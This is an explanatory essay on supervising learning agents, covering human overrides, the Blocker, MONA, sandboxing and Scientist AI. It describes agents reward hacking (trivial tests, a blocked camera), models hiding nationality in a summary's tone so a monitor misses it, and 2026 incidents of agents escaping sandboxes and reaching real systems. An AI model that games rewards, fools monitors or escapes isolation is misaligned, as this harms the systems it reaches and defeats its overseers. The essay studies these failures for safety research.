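Even if a person's corrections are often poor, removing that person once the robot performs better can be a mistake. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) show this in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* with a simulated hospital, where a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician can see the patient's mood and whether the patient is wealthy or poor, but an automated agent cannot. Both can see the patient's level of corticosteroid, a hormone. When that level is low, the chances of good health are as follows.

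| Patient | Physician's choice | Chance without the drug | Chance with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood, wealthy | No drug | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Good mood, poor | Drug | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bad mood, wealthy | Drug | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bad mood, poor | No drug | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The four kinds of patient are equally common. The physician always makes the worse choice, so only 25% of patients do well. An agent that ignores the physician can't tell the patients apart, and 55% do well whether it always gives the drug or never does. The physician's choice shows which option is worse, so an agent that does the opposite makes the better choice for every patient, and 85% do well.

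Over a long series of visits with both hormone levels, the physician's average reward was 19.2, compared with 49.2 for random choices. An agent that learned from its own actions but ignored the physician scored 50.2, hardly better than chance. An agent that took the physician's intended choice into account scored 79.3. Zhang and Bareinboim call this a counterfactual agent, because it estimates what would happen if it did something other than what the physician was about to do. It uses the physician's inclination the way the gambler in the casino uses his own when he learns to play the machine he isn't inclined to play.

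They prove that considering the human's advice never lowers the best achievable return, and that an agent can safely do without the advice if the human's decisions depend only on things the agent can also observe, regardless of how well the human decides. Even a supervisor who steers badly remains useful after training if they react to cyclists that the delivery robot's camera can't detect.

The example is deliberately extreme, since few advisers are wrong every time. Reversing advice also depends on the adviser not changing their behaviour in response, and a physician who noticed the reversals probably would. The agent also needs continued access to the adviser. When Zhang and Bareinboim limited how often the agent could consult the physician, it gained about 11% of the full benefit by asking up to a tenth of the time and 46% by asking up to half the time. The benefit in this example was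 roughly proportional to how often the agent could ask.

### What supervision costs

When learning goes well, the human has less and less to do. HIL-SERL's supervisors began with long takeovers and later needed only short ones. On the tasks where the researchers plotted it, the share of time under human control eventually fell to zero. With HG-DAgger, that share did not fall consistently. In the two-armed backpack task, the human controlled 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the other method. In the two-armed coffee bean task, the shares were 11% and 24%.

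These figures leave out the time people spend watching. A supervisor who hasn't touched the controls for an hour has still spent that hour ready to step in, and if the purpose is to prevent accidents, a single lapse in attention may let one happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to measure how much time this takes. They wanted agents to learn three Atari games without ever taking an action that a human overseer considered catastrophic, such as shooting their own defensive barriers in Space Invaders.

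For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for the action it had proposed. This avoids both credit errors, because the agent is penalised for its own choice and gets no reward from the human's. A neural network called a Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

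The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing a catastrophe, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked kept causing them in all three games. In Pong, this was because the network gradually forgot how bad catastrophes were and the agent had to cause more to relearn it. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place after training, but the Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one trained to seek out the catastrophe.

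These cases were easy for the overseer, who could always prevent the catastrophe at the last moment and needed no skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their method would take years of human time for other Atari games. The rarer a danger is, the more human time it takes to teach a machine to recognise it from human overrides. Suppose a Blocker needs 1,000 examples of a dangerous action. Somebody would have to watch for less than three hours if the agent attempts one every ten seconds, but for 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days, if it attempts one an hour.

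Methods have improved since 2017, but most still need someone to watch. *UniIntervene++* notes that the human operator generally has to monitor the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

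## How far can learning from consequences be restricted without losing capability?

Overrides and corrections deal with one action at a time and require a person or program to be watching when it happens. Developers can also control an agent through its training signal, by limiting which consequences can change its policy. They can prevent earlier steps from getting credit for later results, let the agent act only in simulated or isolated settings, or train a system that does not act at all. Each restriction prevents the agent from learning some harmful things and some useful ones.

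### Cutting the link to later rewards

Suppose a scanner at the laboratory gives the robot a reward of 1 for every parcel it registers, plus 0.2 if the parcel is early. A camera above the scanner ends the delivery after the first scan. If the robot first blocks the camera with a trolley, it can scan the same parcel ten times and earn 10. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

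Fetching the trolley earns nothing by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes it more likely only because the rewards for the ten scans flow back to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that stops this flow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to pick the action a that maximises

r(s_t, a) + E[ Σ_{k≥1} γ^k r_{t+k} ]

where r(s_t, a) is the immediate reward and the sum covers all later rewards. With MONA, it learns to pick the action that maximises

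r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge the step without seeing its consequences. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the algorithm optimizes one step at a time while the overseer's approval takes later steps into account.

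| First step | Immediate reward | Later rewards | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the usual route | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fetch the trolley | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Take a tunnel that the overseer does not know about | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning picks the trolley, while one trained with MONA picks the usual route. Fetching a trolley looks pointless for a delivery, so the overseer doesn't have to guess what it is for. But the tunnel looks pointless too, so the MONA robot never learns to use it, even though it is a genuine short cut.

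The overseer does the job of the critic in an actor-critic method by estimating in advance what each step is worth. The algorithm therefore no longer has to work out which early steps led to a later reward.

### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each main comparison, both methods used the same rewards and approval and differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

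In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but nobody scored how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted it. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

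The second setting used invented loan applications. A model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agents scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher because they had learned to describe one nationality's finances more negatively in the summary, then use that tone to decide. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never detected this.

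In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding agents for mentioning nationality, and the agents still used tone. This suggests that the penalty didn't teach the agents to hide the information. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data the original team released. With ordinary training, a neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the network never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9% of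 games. MONA also stopped the blocking in a network that had started out doing it every time, so it can remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

The programming result depends partly on the model that scored the tests. In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are still correct, so an overseer who rewarded only correctness would have no reason to prefer thorough ones. Lindner replied that the model probably also gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He considers this realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

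MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. A chatbot can also hack in a single step by flattering its user in one reply.

### When the overseer can't tell what a step is worth

In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move, move 37, that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would have difficulty learning such a move, or be unable to learn it, because no human overseer would have approved of it.

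An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the overseer's approval of each step is an exact estimate of how well they would finish the task themselves from there. An agent that always takes the step with the highest total of immediate reward and approval then does at least as well as the overseer, and often better. In theory, a perfect overseer would make MONA's policy optimal. Judging a step is often easier than thinking of it, so an agent may also suggest good steps that would not have occurred to the overseer. But it can't learn to prefer steps whose value the overseer doesn't recognise even after seeing them.

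When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates in the grid experiment, the agent failed more often if it looked only one step ahead. Crediting each action with rewards from a limited number of later steps restored good performance without teaching the agent to block the camera. When the researchers included too many steps, the blocking returned. The right number was easy to find in a grid where they already knew what the hack was, but in a real task they would have to guess.

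Heath tested an overseer that also has to learn. Simple classifiers learned from example games to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and their predictions served as the approval. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera in the tests, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails this often has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. More training could have improved the agent or taught it to hack.

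Overseers could judge steps better if they saw the results, but then a step's results could influence its reward, which MONA is designed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues describe options ranging from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer scores a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | They reject good plans that they could not carry out |
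| Predicts how useful it would be if the agent continued | They reject good plans that they do not understand |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters may predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves and looks at the result | The agent learns to nudge them into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent learns any hack that works in the simulator |
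| Waits for the agent's real result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the loan task, they tested something close to the fourth option. A separate model, which did not learn, read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned again to signal nationality through tone, because this influenced the other model's decisions.

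Filan put to Lindner a different objection, from the researcher Richard Ngo. To approve a step, an overseer has to imagine where it leads, and an agent can exploit the overseer's mistakes. Suppose an AI system writes the opening paragraph of a book. The overseer approves it because they imagine a bestseller, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda. The agent then gets credit for the first step of a harmful plan, even though no later reward was passed back to that step.

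Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this. Their analysis of incentives shows that a MONA agent still gains by making its current step look good, but not by using that step to make later rewards or approval easier to get. Lindner adds that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and he expects that most plans an agent stumbles on would look worse. This expectation is reasonable when steps are small and the overseer understands them. It is less convincing when the agent can predict the overseer's reactions much better than the overseer can judge the agent's plans.

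### Rewarding steps or final answers

Many developers already score the individual steps of a solution as well as its result, a practice called process supervision. The MONA experiments show that this is not enough to prevent hacking. The ordinary agents also received a score for their tests or summaries, but the reward for the final result still reinforced those earlier steps, so the agents learned to write tests and summaries that increased that reward.

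| | Later rewards flow back | Later rewards do not flow back |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result earns a reward | Earlier steps learn from the result | Only the last step learns |
| Every step earns a score | Earlier steps must look good and also serve the result | Earlier steps must only look good (MONA) |

Rewarding final answers has nevertheless worked very well where a computer can check them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that learned to reason mainly from whether its final answers were correct. One version's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its developers gave up on scoring individual steps because they found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and models learned to exploit the scorer.

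This conflicts less with MONA than it seems to, because Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. A long chain of reasoning followed by one answer therefore counts as a single step. The methods differ when an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again, as it does when operating a computer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately.

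Silver and Sutton object to overseers who judge plans without seeing their results, but MONA deliberately relies on one. If the reward measures exactly what people want, as in Go, rejecting unfamiliar plans only reduces capability. But when the reward is flawed, an unfamiliar plan with a high reward may be a discovery or may exploit the flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that flawed rewards can cause misbehavior beyond the tasks where they occur. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the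 same degree. The experiment did not include MONA or compare step rewards with outcome rewards, so it does not show which method would best prevent these problems.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers could still notice most reward hacking and repair the reward. That has since become harder. Anthropic says that by spring 2026, reward hacks and faulty settings were appearing in its training environments faster than its staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

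### Acting only in isolation

Developers can confine later consequences to a harmless setting instead of hiding them from the learner. A robot can practise in a simulator, and a programming agent can work in a sandbox, a computer environment with no access to outside systems. Training can still credit earlier steps for later rewards, so the agent can discover plans that no overseer would have approved. It can also discover hacks, but only those that work inside the sandbox.

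How much capability an agent loses by learning only in a sandbox depends on what the sandbox leaves out. A proof checker returns the same result in a sandbox as outside one, and so do many programs. For tasks that rely on them, an agent can get nearly all the benefit of acting, including the self-generated data that helped language models. However, a delivery robot can't learn to drive on ice in a simulated campus that has none. For the same reason, it can't learn tricks that depend on details missing from the simulation, such as exploiting the places where supervisors stop watching.

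This form of control failed at OpenAI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents escaped from a sealed sandbox and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers in three incidents, after an outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet. Both companies then paused some of their reinforcement learning.

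OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept some larger reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. While the largest run was on hold, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other workloads were also waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

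Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By August 31, it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed a better monitor.

Neither company's account says how much these pauses affected learning. A pause mainly delays learning, because the agent can learn the same things afterwards. Permanently removing an environment, or cutting it off from the internet, changes what the agent can learn. To measure that effect, a company would have to train similar models with and without the restriction and compare them, and neither account describes such a comparison.

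Isolation can also mislead an agent about which systems are real. According to Anthropic's preliminary investigation, the models in its incidents had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have dismissed evidence of the real internet. They had also been told, falsely, that they had no internet access, which may have made the real systems look fake. Anthropic now recommends phrasing limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the sandbox fails, instead of as descriptions of the environment.

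Anthropic warns that agents are more likely to exceed their limits when a sandbox lacks something the task requires, because they often look for some other way to succeed if a target is offline or a task is impossible. It therefore asks evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution before they start.

Both companies have added monitors that can stop an agent while it works. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the activity if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's monitor for evaluations blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. If a monitor blocks an agent this way during training, the block is an override, and the agent could learn to avoid the monitor, as the delivery robot learned to avoid the crossing. Anthropic says it modified the training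 version of its monitor to avoid rewarding evasion, but does not explain how.

### Learning without acting

The most severe restriction is to train a system that never acts. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would learn from data to explain the world and answer questions about it, giving a probability with each answer. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

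A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a model predicts each morning whether the campus shop will run out of parcel boxes, and training rewards it if the prediction comes true. If it predicts a shortage, people rush to buy boxes and cause one, so the prediction is always right. If it predicts no shortage, people buy at the usual rate and the shop runs out on 20% of days, so the prediction is right only 80% of the time. Training would therefore teach the model to cause shortages by predicting them.

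Bengio and colleagues suggest using a fixed training objective that does not depend on the model's interactions with the world. For example, the model could learn from a record of past sales, which its predictions did not influence. They also suggest restricting the model to hypothetical questions. In the shop, somebody could ask it how many boxes people would buy if nobody saw the prediction. Both measures prevent an answer from getting credit for its effects.

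The Scientist AI proposal relies on passive learning being good enough, even for causal questions that observations alone may not settle. Bengio and colleagues present only a research plan, so nobody can yet compare how capable a Scientist AI would be with an agent trained at the same cost.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents would outcompete "Tool AIs", systems that only supply information and leave people to approve and carry out any action. Gwern expects Tool AIs to be less intelligent, less efficient and less useful. To learn well, a system has to decide which data to study, which calculations to run and when to stop, and a system that learns from the consequences of these decisions should make better ones. An agent would also be more valuable commercially because nobody would have to approve each action, which gives developers a reason to turn tools into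 agents.

The combination lock and the tandem experiment both support the claim about data. But someone else could have tried the lock, as long as the learner could tell them which combinations to test.

### Choosing experiments without pursuing goals

Gwern's argument covers several kinds of choice, and some are much riskier than others.

| Choice | Example | Where it takes effect | What its score could depend on |
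|---|---|---|---|
| Which calculation to run | Simulate the north route in more detail | Inside the computer | Accuracy for a given amount of computing |
| Which records to study | Read more logs of trips through the south door | Inside the computer | Predictions about trips it has not studied |
| Which experiment to request | Ask a technician to try the gate at noon | In the world, if a person agrees | How much the result should teach |
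| How to achieve a goal | Drive through the gate to deliver a parcel | In the world | Success at the goal |

A system can choose experiments without any reward for what they bring about. Suppose it considers two explanations of why the gate is sometimes locked equally likely. If the technician tries the gate at noon, the first explanation gives a 90% chance of finding it open and the second a 10% chance. At six o'clock, the chances are 60% and 40%. The expected information from a test is the uncertainty about its result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the right explanation were known:

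noon: 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

six o'clock: 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits

The system requests the test at noon. It scores the request using only its current beliefs, so it has the score before anybody runs the test. The system gains nothing from the gate being open or from a parcel arriving on time.

This answers part of Gwern's objection, since such a system can choose its data without learning to pursue goals in the world. But information can itself become a goal. If training rewarded the total information from a long series of experiments, the system could get credit for anything that led to more experiments, such as persuading people to give it a bigger laboratory. Following MONA, training could instead score each request separately and let people judge whether it is worth making for the sake of later ones. The system would then be poor at proposing equipment that becomes useful only after years,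 unless a person saw its value. Somebody would also still have to check each request for harm, because the most informative test may be a harmful one, such as breaking a lock to see how it works.

Waiting for people to run each test would still be slow. Where a computer can run the tests safely, people could approve a class of experiments in advance. This would recover much of the speed, but it would also let the system act in a limited way inside a sandbox.

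Even a system that only gives advice might recommend that it become an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. The tool itself may be the most powerful of these resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. This argument applies to a system that searches for the most effective plan, but less to one that estimates the outcome of a plan a person has suggested. The person and the system could still search together if the person asked about thousands of plans and carried out the one with the highest estimate.

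Bengio and colleagues also expect some developers to build agents anyway. They propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. The agent still learns from the consequences of its actions, even though the guardrail need not learn from the consequences of its decisions. If the agent's learning rule gives it credit for avoiding blocks, the agent may learn to choose harmful actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.
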